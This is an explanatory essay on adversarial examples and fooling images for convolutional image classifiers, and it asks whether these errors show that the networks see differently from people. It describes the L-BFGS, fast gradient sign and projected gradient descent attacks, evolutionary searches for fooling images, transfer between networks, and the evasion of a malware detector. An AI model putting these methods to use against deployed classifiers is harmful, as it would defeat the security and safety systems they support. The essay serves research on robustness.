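# Do adversarial and fooling images show that convolutional networks see unlike humans?

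## How a network labels an image, and the argument from its strange errors

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that learns from labelled photographs to name what a new photograph shows. After 2012 these networks became the leading method of image recognition, and by 2015 one had made fewer errors than a trained person on the field's standard test. In the same years researchers found two kinds of image that the networks label very strangely. An *adversarial example* is an image with a small change computed to make a given network label it differently, though people still label it as before. A *fooling image* is one that people cannot recognise but a network assigns to a class with high confidence. Many concluded that the networks do not see as people do. Whether they were right depends on how the networks arrive at a label, how people respond to the same images, and what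 "see alike" means.

### From pixels to a label

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A grey image has one number per pixel, for its brightness, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, and one of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, where they write a classifier as a function whose only input is an image's *m* pixel values and whose output is one of *k* labels. Each image can be treated as a point in a space with *m* dimensions, one for each pixel value. The classifier divides that space into regions, one for each label, and the surfaces where the regions meet are its decision boundaries.

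The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, with a separate set of weights for each label. *Lecture 2* (2025) of Stanford's computer vision course, CS231n, works through an example with a four-pixel picture and three possible labels (cat, dog and ship). The pixel values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, plus a constant of 3.2, so the dog score is (1.5 × 56) + (1.3 × 231) + (2.1 × 24) + (0 × 2) + 3.2 = 437.9. The cat score is −96.8. The picture is of a cat, so these weights are bad, and training changes them.

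A convolutional network also multiplies and adds, but it does so locally and in stages. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) presented the network now known as AlexNet. Its first layer has 96 filters, each an 11-by-11-pixel grid of weights. The program slides each filter across the image, computes a weighted sum of the pixels underneath at each position, and replaces negative results with zero. This produces a map of where a certain pattern occurs in the image. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps, and so responds to combinations of patterns over a wider area. After some of the layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, which makes exact position matter less. Towards the end, AlexNet drops the spatial arrangement and represents the whole image as 4,096 numbers, from which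 the final layer computes a score for each of 1,000 labels. Researchers call the patterns that the layers respond to *features*. Nobody chose these features, because AlexNet's filters started as random noise and training set all 60 million of the network's adjustable numbers.

One step remains, from scores to probabilities. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

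p(label *i*) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_k))

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities over the fixed list of classes always add up to 1, and they depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of −10, −20 and −20 therefore give the first class a probability above 0.999, even if the image offers little evidence for that class. The probability the output layer gives a class is the network's *confidence*, and it measures how strongly that class scores relative to the others on the list. If the list has no entry for "none of these", the network still labels every image with one of the listed classes.

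Training also needs a *loss*, a measure of how wrong the network is. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, which is 0.4 when that probability is 0.67 and 2.4 when it is 0.09. The *gradient* of the loss is a list of numbers, one for each quantity the loss depends on. Xu's *Lecture 7*, slides from a machine-learning course at Georgia Tech, describes each number as a measure of how much the output, here the loss, will change if that quantity changes by a small amount. A computer finds the gradient by applying the chain rule of calculus repeatedly, from the last layer back to the first. To train the network, a program takes the gradient with respect to the weights and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

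The same calculation can continue one step further back, to the pixels. With the weights held fixed, the gradient gives how much a small increase in each pixel value would raise or lower the loss on this image. In the four-pixel example, the gradient of the dog score is the list of dog weights, so adding one unit to the third pixel raises the score by 2.1, and adding one unit to the fourth leaves it unchanged. In a photograph with 150,528 values, anyone with access to the network can use the gradient to change all the values at once, each very slightly, towards a label of their choosing. Nobody can compute such a gradient for a human brain, so the first adversarial and fooling images all came from searches directed at networks rather than at people, a difference that matters for the argument below.

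### Three datasets, and the result of 2012

Most of the experiments use one of three collections of images. MNIST, which LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe in *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits*, has 60,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each a greyscale image of a digit, 28 by 28 pixels. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a collection of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, divided evenly among ten classes such as airplane, cat, frog and truck. Of these images, 50,000 are for training.

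ImageNet is far larger. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) counted 14,197,122 labelled images in 21,841 categories. The yearly competition of the same name used 1,000 of those categories, including more than a hundred dog breeds, and about 1.2 million training photographs. Each photograph has one official label even if it shows several objects, so the competition's usual score is the *top-5 error*, the share of photographs whose official label is not among the system's five best guesses.

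In 2012 a group of AlexNets, with their outputs averaged, won the competition with a top-5 error of 15.3%, more than ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error fell to 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest.

This result made a comparison with human vision seem reasonable. The network took in raw pixels, had learned its own features from ordinary photographs, and performed a task that people could also attempt on the same pictures. Russakovsky and colleagues tested this with human annotators. The first practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images, at about one a minute, by picking up to five labels from the list of 1,000. The annotator's error was 5.1%, against 6.8% on the same images for GoogLeNet, the winning network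 of 2014. A second annotator, who had practised on only 100 images, got 12.0% of 258 wrong. Early in 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a network with an error of 4.94%, to its authors' knowledge the first published result below the human figure. They added that this did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general.

That caution was justified, because the human error rate of 5.1% comes from one person, and much of it has little to do with eyesight. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed 28 of the annotator's errors to fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, and another 18 to not realising that the right label was on the list. Still, by 2015 nobody could dismiss the comparison with humans by saying that the networks were bad at the task.

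### The argument

Against this background, two discoveries in 2013 and 2014 were startling. Szegedy and colleagues could alter a network's answer with changes too small to see, and a second group soon made patterns that were meaningless to people but that a network labelled with near certainty. An imperceptible change does not turn one object into another, so almost anyone would have expected a network that had learned to recognise objects to keep its answer.

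The argument that many drew from the two results runs as follows.

1. Some changes that people cannot see, or can barely see, make the network change its answer.
2. Some images in which people see nothing recognisable receive a label from the network with near certainty.
3. People do neither of these things.
4. Two observers who see alike respond alike to the same images.
5. Therefore the network does not see as people do.

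Premise 4 usually goes unstated, though the argument needs it.

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, gave an early, explicit version of this argument in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. He presented the main part to a reading group in November 2014, added rougher notes on two papers from the following month, and posted the notes in August 2019. They make the argument twice, with different conclusions. From the adversarial examples alone, Shalizi inferred, in what he called a "speculative thought", that the "perceptual feature space" of people is very different from the network's. After adding the fooling images, he concluded that "human iso-classification contours are nothing at all like" those of the network. An iso-classification contour joins images that a given observer classifies in the same way. The first conclusion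 is about which patterns an observer responds to and the second is about how an observer sorts images, and one can accept the second while doubting the first.

Shalizi's notes also raise the two questions that most challenge the argument. The first, which concerns premise 3, is what adversarial examples look like to people. He suggested finding out on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Premise 3 is an empirical claim and needs testing, even if it seems obvious, and "people see no difference" is a weaker claim than "the difference has no effect on people". A fair test would search for images that disrupt human perception as deliberately as researchers had searched for images that disrupt a network. Shalizi was unsure how to do this with people, and wondered whether some physiological measure of bewilderment could take the place of the network's confidence. He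 also considered using monkeys. Neuroscientists had shown in 1984 that certain cells in the macaque brain respond selectively to faces, some of them even to faces with the features rearranged. In principle, one could evolve images that excite such a cell as much as possible. If those images looked nothing like faces, premise 3 would be much less secure.

He also asked whether the fault is specific to neural networks. Perhaps any classifier that works on so many numbers at once would fail in the same way, and he wanted someone to try it on a support vector machine, an older method that separates two classes by the widest possible gap. David Choi, a member of the audience, offered a geometrical reason to expect this. In a space of many dimensions, nearly all the volume of a solid body lies close to its surface. The outermost 1% of a ball's radius holds about 3% of its volume in three dimensions,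 but more than 99.99% in 1,000 dimensions. If the region of images that a classifier calls "dog" is like such a body, almost every dog picture lies very near a boundary, and a small change in the right direction moves it across. This is only a suggestion, since nobody had shown that the regions have that shape. If it is correct, the strange errors would tell us little about convolutional networks in particular, and we would still have to explain how people avoid them, if they do.

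### Four things that "see alike" can mean

Shalizi's two conclusions already pull apart two meanings of the phrase, and there are at least four.

In the weakest sense, two observers see alike if they give the *same answers* on some set of images. Networks and people came close to this early on with ordinary photographs. In Russakovsky and colleagues' comparison, the first annotator and GoogLeNet were both right on 1,352 of the 1,500 images, or 90%.

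Requiring the *same errors* is a stricter test, because two observers can be equally accurate and go wrong on different images. The percentages imply that the annotator missed about 76 of the images and GoogLeNet about 102, with 30 in common. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have shared about five, so they agreed on which images are difficult far more than chance predicts. Some of that agreement comes from the photographs themselves, since about five had a wrong official label and pictures crowded with objects gave both trouble. The kinds of error differed considerably. GoogLeNet missed 22 images because the object was very small or thin, and the annotator missed none for that reason. Photographs with a colour or contrast filter accounted for 13 of the network's errors and one of the annotator's. Fine distinctions caused 28 of the human errors but only seven of the network's.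 Two people also make different errors. Of the 204 images that both annotators labelled, both missed five, and just one of them missed each of another 25. The standard for a network should therefore be the agreement between two people, which is well short of perfect.

Observers may also give the same answers for different reasons. They use the *same features* if the same patterns in the image determine both their answers. Shalizi recalls a story, which he calls apocryphal, about a network trained to tell tanks from trucks in aerial photographs that learned to detect parking lots instead. Such a network gives the right answers as long as each kind of vehicle appears in its usual surroundings, so its score on ordinary test photographs cannot show which patterns it relies on. To find out, an experimenter has to separate patterns that normally occur together.

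Finally, two observers may draw the *same boundaries between categories* across all possible images, nearly all of which no camera will ever produce. Adversarial and fooling images bear most directly on this sense. If premise 3 holds, a perturbed photograph of a dog lies inside the region that people call "dog" and outside the network's, so the boundaries differ at that point by definition. It does not follow as directly that the features differ. Two observers might respond to the same patterns but weigh them slightly differently, and near a boundary a slight difference may be enough to change the label. Whether the argument can justify the step from boundaries to features is a question about its validity, separate from the truth of its premises. Even the conclusion about boundaries depends on premise 3 being true of people who see the same images and have to choose from the same list of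 labels.

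## Changes too small to see that alter the network's answer

Szegedy and colleagues found their adversarial examples in 2013 by setting up a search problem. Take an image *x* that a classifier *f* labels correctly, choose some other label *l*, and look for the smallest change *r* that makes the classifier give the chosen label:

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The quantity ‖r‖₂ is the *L2 norm* of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The second condition keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1, so the result is still a valid image. The problem includes no measure of human perception, so the altered image will look like the original only if the smallest *r* is very small.

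Solving this problem exactly is hard in general, so Szegedy and colleagues solved an easier one:

minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The first term penalises large changes, the loss penalises any answer other than *l*, and the constant *c* sets the balance between them. L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, follows the gradient with respect to the pixels until the sum stops falling. The program repeats this for different values of *c* to find a small change that still produces the label *l*. The routine can get stuck at a change that is better only than similar ones, so an even smaller change may produce the same label.

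### Ostriches and unreadable digits

Szegedy and colleagues used the search to make AlexNet label photographs "ostrich", and it gave that label to every altered photograph they displayed. The distortion, measured as the root mean square of the changes to the pixel values, averaged 0.0065 over 64 randomly chosen examples, or about 1.7 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. They had to magnify the changes ten times to make them visible in print. They reported that the search succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied, including a car detector built on a network trained on about ten million YouTube images.

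Their experiments on the MNIST digits compared these computed changes with random ones. Computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, left the digits hardly readable to people, but accuracy was still 51%. So these networks tolerate much larger changes when the changes are not designed to fool them. This also explains why years of testing on ordinary photographs had not revealed the problem.

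### Why many tiny changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues could only guess at the cause of adversarial examples. They compared them to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line, although a random draw will almost never hit one. Similarly, they suggested, the space of images is full of tiny pockets where a network gives wrong answers. They attributed these pockets to how much a deep network differs from a simple weighted sum.

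Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued the opposite, that the networks behave too much like a weighted sum. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x. If an attacker adds a change η to the image, the score becomes

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

An attacker who can change each value by at most ε raises the score most by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. The score then rises by ε·m·n, where *n* is the number of values and *m* the average size of a weight. Adding more pixels increases this total without making any single change larger.

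Consider a photograph with 150,528 values, each with a weight of size 0.01. If every value changes by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, and the signs are chosen so that the effects add up, the score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9. If the score is the gap between two classes, the softmax function converts that change into a rise from 1% to about 79% in the losing class's probability. With random signs, most of the effects cancel. The typical total grows only with the square root of the number of values, so it is about 388 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015. The chosen signs move the score nearly 400 times as far as random ones, although each value changes by the same amount in both cases.

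A deep network is not a single weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that its designers keep it close to one because such networks are easier to train. In AlexNet, for example, each unit outputs either a weighted sum or zero. If a network is nearly linear around an image, its gradient there can stand in for the weights. This gives the *fast gradient sign method*:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

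Here J is the loss, θ the network's weights and *y* the correct label. The sign function keeps only the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss, and the attacker moves every value by ε in that direction. The method needs one gradient calculation, while the 2013 search needed many.

With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this single step made a linear softmax classifier get 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network got 87.15% of the altered images wrong at ε = 0.1. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, went from 1.6% to 99% error at telling 3s from 7s.

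A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so anyone can see it. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that each MNIST pixel is in effect either ink or no ink, and that people read such digits easily. The MNIST figures therefore show networks failing on visibly altered digits that people can still read. Photographs provide better evidence about invisible changes. Goodfellow and colleagues changed GoogLeNet's answer to a photograph with an alteration about as large as the smallest bit of the image encoding.

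They also increased ε gradually along the chosen direction and plotted the scores of all ten digits. The scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. If the wrong answers lay in tiny pockets, they would have come and gone as ε increased. This is good evidence against the comparison with rational numbers, at least for that network.

### Budgets and repeated steps

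Since a large enough change can alter anyone's answer, researchers set a *perturbation budget*, the largest change an attack may make. The fast gradient sign method measures this change by the *L-infinity norm*, the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget can instead limit the *L2 norm*, which combines the changes across the whole image. The choice of norm affects which changes are allowed. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value of a 150,528-value photograph by 1/255 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.004 and an L2 norm of about 1.5. Turning one pixel of a greyscale image from black to white gives 1 for both norms.

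The gradient describes the network only near the point where it was computed, so one large step uses the budget poorly. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each. Every step moved each pixel value by 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, and the program then clipped any value that had moved too far from the original. For example, if a pixel starts at 100 and the budget is 8, its value must stay between 92 and 108, so the program changes 109 back to 108.

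Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on Inception v3, a convolutional network, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The one-step attack halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budget, 2 out of 255, but did little more damage as the budget rose to 32. Accuracy fell almost to zero only near 128, where the noise made the pictures unrecognisable to people as well. Repeated steps fooled the network more often with much finer changes. A variant that aimed for the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability made it misclassify most images at fairly small budgets.

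Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the repeated attack the standard one, under the name *projected gradient descent*:

x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x^t, y)) )

L is again the loss, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget to the nearest one inside. According to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a software collection of such attacks, the main addition to Kurakin and colleagues' method is that the search restarts from many random points within the budget. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.3 and took 40 steps of 0.01. On CIFAR-10, they allowed changes of up to 8 out of 255 and trained with seven steps of 2.

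For each of five images from each collection, Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points. The searches ended at points far apart but with very similar losses. An ordinary image therefore has many adversarial examples around it, nearly all about equally damaging. The researchers took this as a sign that no other gradient-based method would find much more damaging examples, though they could not rule out that a few isolated ones exist.

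How robust a network seems depends heavily on the attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on large one-step changes, the networks learned to handle those particular changes and showed no resistance to projected gradient descent. Reports of *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under attack, are accordingly only as good as the strongest attack that someone tried. (The main purpose of the work was *adversarial training*, which means training a network on the worst changes found for it at each step.)

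The basic procedure is older than this line of papers. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) followed a classifier's gradient in small steps and projected the result back whenever it went beyond a maximum distance from the original. They were mainly concerned with security, and found that adding as few as five to ten keywords to a malicious PDF almost always got it past a malware detector built on a linear support vector machine. To illustrate the method, they also altered a handwritten 3 until a linear support vector machine labelled it 7, although it only weakly resembled a 7. Shalizi's notes had asked whether a support vector machine would fail in the same way as a neural network, and Biggio and colleagues had already shown that it could.

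In a second run they added a term that rewarded similarity to real 7s, and the program produced an image that looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. The same classifier can therefore have adversarial examples that look meaningless to people and others that do not, depending on what the attacker searches for.

### When one pixel turns a 6 into a 5

Researchers usually limit the size of the change and assume that people would still give the image the same label. *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (Kumar, 2018) gives a counterexample in which two images differ in a single pixel, by less than 1% in L2 terms, but people read one as a 6 and the other as a 5. This can happen because block-shaped versions of the two digits differ only in the piece that closes the lower loop.

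A network that answered "6" to both pictures would be wrong about the second, however small the change. An L-infinity budget of 8 out of 255 would exclude Kumar's pair if the pixel goes from black to white, but that norm has a different problem at large budgets. Mądry and colleagues noted that a budget of more than half the pixel range is enough to turn any picture into uniform grey, which no observer could label. They were disputing an earlier paper's claim of 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7.

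A small norm is therefore evidence that people will give the same label, but it doesn't guarantee it. The evidence is strong for the ostrich photographs, because a change of 1.7 steps in 255 spread over a whole photograph is very hard to see. It is weaker for digits altered by 0.25 or 0.3, so someone has to look at the pictures. Szegedy and colleagues and Goodfellow and colleagues both relied on looking, and neither group reported a controlled test with human observers.

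### Examples that fool networks they were not made for

Szegedy and colleagues found that some adversarial examples *transfer*, meaning that an example computed for one network also fools another, which makes such examples less likely to be accidents of a single network's training. In their most demanding test, they split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained three small networks. A and B differed in size and learned from the first half. C was the same size as A but learned from the second half. The researchers then altered test digits to fool one network and showed them to the others, first with the smallest change that worked and then with that change enlarged to a standard deviation of 0.1.

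| Digits altered to fool | Shown to | Errors, smallest change | Errors, enlarged change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (first half) | B (first half) | 26.2% | 98% |
| B (first half) | A (first half) | 6.25% | 96% |
| A (first half) | C (second half) | 5.9% | 43% |
| B (first half) | C (second half) | 5.1% | 22% |
| C (second half) | A (first half) | 8.2% | 27% |
| C (second half) | B (first half) | 8.2% | 50% |
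| Random noise of equal size | A, B and C | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

The smallest changes that fool one network often fail to fool another, as expected, since they move an image only just across the first network's boundary. Enlarged versions of these changes cause 8 to 18 times as many errors as noise does in a network trained on none of the same images. This is strong evidence that the two networks learned something in common from different examples of the same digits.

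Szegedy and colleagues also tested six MNIST models on examples made for one another, and the evidence is more mixed than it first appears in their table. One heavily constrained linear model misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered training digits and between 21.1% and 24.8% of the examples made for four of the other five models, so those examples had hardly any effect on it. The effect is clearer in networks that made no errors on the unaltered digits. One such network misclassified 20.3% of the examples made for another, which misclassified only 6.6% of the examples made for the first.

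None of these MNIST models was convolutional, as Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested five convolutional networks on 100 ImageNet photographs that all five labelled correctly. When the photographs were altered to fool one network, each of the others mislabelled between 61% and 95% of them. The average distortion, though, was about 23 on the 0-to-255 scale, some fourteen times that of the ostrich photographs. It was also above the limit of 16 that Kurakin and colleagues had kept to because changes of that size look like slight noise, if people notice them at all. Changes below 2 fooled the network they were made for but did not transfer well to others. The evidence that people cannot see adversarial changes and the evidence that the same changes can fool many networks therefore come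 largely from changes of different sizes.

Networks shared a wrong label much less often when it was chosen in advance. When Liu and colleagues altered images to make one network give a particular label, other networks almost never gave that label. They gave it much more often when the images were altered to fool several networks at once.

### What linearity leaves unexplained

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that transfer occurs because every network resembles the linear classifier that one could train on the same data. The networks would then have similar weights, so a change that follows one network's weights would also follow the others'. To test this, they showed a linear softmax classifier the digits that had fooled their maxout network. When the two classifiers were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a radial basis function network,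 a very different kind of classifier that is confident only close to stored examples. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linearity was a major cause of transfer but conceded that it did not explain every shared error.

This explanation fits large networks less well. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their ImageNet networks were almost perpendicular to one another, so a small step in the best direction for attacking one network had almost no effect on another. Yet adversarial examples still transferred between them. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that alignment clearly mattered in small MNIST networks, where pairs trained to have parallel gradients shared about 92% of successful attacks and pairs trained to have perpendicular ones shared about 17%. These results may be compatible, because a change fourteen times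 as large needs only a fourteenth of the alignment to move a linear score equally far. But it remains unclear why separately trained networks have even that much in common. One proposal is that they all learn *non-robust features*, patterns that do predict the label but that a small change can reverse.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected to the linear argument. The push ε·m·n grows with the number of pixels, but so does the ordinary score w·x, and their ratio is what matters. They tested this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of pixels by more than 50, and training a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and the changes needed to fool them looked equally large. This shows that the number of pixels alone does not cause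 the problem. It is weaker evidence about photographs, because enlarging a digit by interpolation adds pixels without adding the fine detail of a real high-resolution picture.

They also built a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples. The images in both classes have random noise in the left half, but the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the black half through grey to white, at which point people change their answer too. Linearity is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples, and which patterns the weights pick out also matters.

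Tanay and Griffin noticed that the change that fools a linear classifier on real digits is easy to see and looks roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, while the change that fools GoogLeNet is invisible, with a pattern like fine-grained noise. An explanation that works for linear classifiers may therefore miss what is peculiar to deep networks. Mądry and colleagues also found that some of the changes that fooled their networks pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, which could not happen if the networks were linear across the whole range of allowed changes.

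Tanay and Griffin themselves propose that tiny changes can alter the answer because the boundary between classes is tilted towards the natural images. If all natural images lay on a flat sheet of paper, the boundary would be like a wall that could stand upright or lean until it was almost parallel to the paper. The wall sorts the natural images identically at any angle, as long as it meets the paper along the same line. But a leaning wall passes just above many of the images on one side, so a tiny move off the paper crosses it. Training penalises errors on natural images and so does little to keep the wall upright. For linear classifiers, Tanay and Griffin proved that tilting can bring the boundary arbitrarily close to the images without hurting accuracy, and showed in experiments that stronger constraints on the weights reduce the tilt. They did not extend the proof to the curved boundaries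 of deep networks.

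## Meaningless images the network labels with confidence

An adversarial example stays close to a recognisable picture, but the network no longer gives it the label that people still would. A search for fooling images has no original to stay close to. It usually finds images that resemble television static or abstract patterns, to which the network gives labels that people would reject. An explanation of one failure may not cover the other. Tanay and Griffin proposed that a tilted boundary passes close to natural photographs, which would explain why tiny changes have large effects, but fooling images can lie far from any photograph.

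### Breeding images for a network

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made their images with an evolutionary algorithm. The program stores the best image it has found so far for each class. At each step it picks a stored image, changes it at random and runs the result through the network. The new image replaces the stored image for any class in which it gets a higher confidence. The program needs only the network's output probabilities, not its gradients.

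The researchers represented the images in two ways. In the *direct encoding*, every pixel value is a number that starts at random and changes independently of the others. Each number initially has a 10% chance of changing at each step, and that rate halves every 1,000 generations. In the *indirect encoding*, a small program called a compositional pattern-producing network draws the image. It takes a pixel's coordinates (x, y) and outputs its brightness or colour, using simple functions such as sines and Gaussians. A Gaussian of x makes the picture symmetrical because it has the same value at equal distances left and right of the centre. A sine of y makes bands that repeat down the picture. One random change to the program can alter the whole picture.

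Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that the patterned images would be recognisable. On a website called PicBreeder, people had already used the same encoding to breed pictures of objects by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. AlexNet's top label for such a picture was often related to the name its breeder had given it, so the encoding can produce images that both people and the network recognise. When the search selected images by the network's confidence instead of human choice, it mostly found ones that people could not recognise.

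| Network and training images | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet, MNIST | Patterned | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | Patterned | 5,000 | 88.11% |

LeNet, a small convolutional network, misread only 0.94% of ordinary test digits. AlexNet's median confidence for patterned images is about as high as for real photographs it labels correctly (86.7%), and well above its median for all test photographs (60.3%). The direct encoding did much worse on ImageNet, but its images still reached at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes.

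That low median depended on how long the search ran. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the experiment and got 25.9% with the original settings. When they raised the number of images tried per class from 8,000 to 50,000, AlexNet's median rose to 99.9%. They also used a simpler search that starts from a black image, changes one colour value of one random pixel at a time, and keeps the change if the confidence rises. After 50,000 tries, ResNet-50, a much deeper convolutional network, labelled the results with a median confidence of 98%, although the search had changed only about 1.25% of the pixels. So images without elaborate patterns can produce the effect, even in a newer network than AlexNet.

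### What the images contain

Many of the patterned images include a feature typical of their class. The "starfish" combines orange with a watery blue, the "baseball" has red stitches against white, and the "remote control" has rows of buttons. Digits labelled 1 tend to have vertical bars. Some images are recognisable to people who know the label. Nguyen and colleagues judged these similarities by looking at the images, so they left open whether people could pick the network's label from a list.

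Many images also repeat one element over and over. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand, the network's confidence fell slightly for many images, so the extra copies had been raising it. The researchers inferred that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized parts of objects rather than their overall arrangement, because a network that had learned the arrangement should be less confident about an endless grid of buttons. The inference is plausible, but a small fall in selected images is modest evidence for a general claim about what networks learn.

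The search had the most difficulty with cats and dogs, and Nguyen and colleagues offered two possible reasons. The network may have learned these classes better because ImageNet has many cat and dog photographs. Or similar classes may split the probability, since an image that scores high for "Japanese spaniel" will probably also score high for "Blenheim spaniel". If the second explanation is right, a fooling image that gets low confidence for one breed may still have scored high for several.

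Fooling images also transfer between networks. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to 64.4% of the images evolved on one of them, but both gave that label at least 99% confidence for only 6.1% of the images. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which differ in design, agreed on 20.7% of the images evolved on one and 17.3% of those evolved on the other. Both rates are far above the 0.1% expected from random choice among 1,000 labels, so some of the patterns must be common to networks trained on the same photographs. But most of the images depend on peculiarities of one design. Combining designs reduced the problem, but a search that had to raise the average confidence of three networks still reached 90% or more for 231 classes within 4,000 generations.

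### No "none of these" on the list

People can answer that a picture shows nothing in particular, but AlexNet has to choose one of its 1,000 classes. One could therefore object that the experiment gave people and the network different tasks.

The lack of a "none of these" option explains why the network labels static at all, but not why it does so with confidence. A network can give an unfamiliar image about the same score for all 1,000 classes, so that each gets a probability of about 0.1%. For one class to get 99% while the others stay level, something in the image must put its score about 11.5 above theirs, since e^11.5 is roughly 99 × 999.

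The objection is stronger when it concerns training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives the example of a model trained only to tell trucks from cars, which may confidently label a dog "truck" if the dog happens to share some of the features that separate trucks from cars. Its training never required it to learn what makes something a vehicle. Nguyen and colleagues had proposed much the same explanation. A *discriminative* model learns p(y|x), the probability of label *y* given image *x*. A *generative* model also learns p(x), the probability of the image itself, and could lower its confidence when p(x) is very low. In their view, a discriminative model may assign a class far more of image space than photographs of that class occupy, and images deep inside that region can get high confidence however little they resemble a photograph.

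On this reading, the 99% for "starfish" is the network's confidence in that label on the assumption that the picture belongs to one of the thousand classes. "Starfish" is a reasonable label for a picture in starfish orange and water blue. The second premise of the argument in the opening section remains true, but it compares the network's choice among those classes with people's answers to a different question.

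There is also a mathematical reason to expect high confidence on strange inputs. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks like AlexNet, whose units output either a weighted sum or zero. Such a network divides its inputs into a finite number of regions and is exactly linear within each. If one multiplies an input by ever larger numbers, it eventually stays in one region, where the gap between the class scores almost always grows without limit and the confidence approaches 100%. Pixel values are bounded, however, so the result does not guarantee arbitrarily high confidence for images, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out. Hein and colleagues also showed that training can lower the confidence far from the training data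 with little effect on ordinary test error. The high confidence therefore results from the usual training, and convolutional networks can learn to behave otherwise.

### Adding the missing answer

Nguyen and colleagues tried to fix this by training a new network with an extra class for fooling images, then ran the search again.

Training on fooling images did not make networks resistant to new ones on MNIST. The researchers started with 6,000 fooling images and added 1,000 more in each later round. The median confidence for newly evolved images fell to 72.5% for the fourth network but was back at 99.15% for the fifteenth, by which time about a quarter of the training images were fooling images. On ImageNet, a single round with 9,000 patterned images cut the median from 88.1% to 11.7%. The researchers suspected that such patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits.

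That success is more limited than it looks. When Nguyen and colleagues gave the retrained network 70 recognisable pictures from PicBreeder, it put 45 of them in the fooling class. It had learned to detect the style of the drawing program. A person rejects static because it contains no object, whatever program made it.

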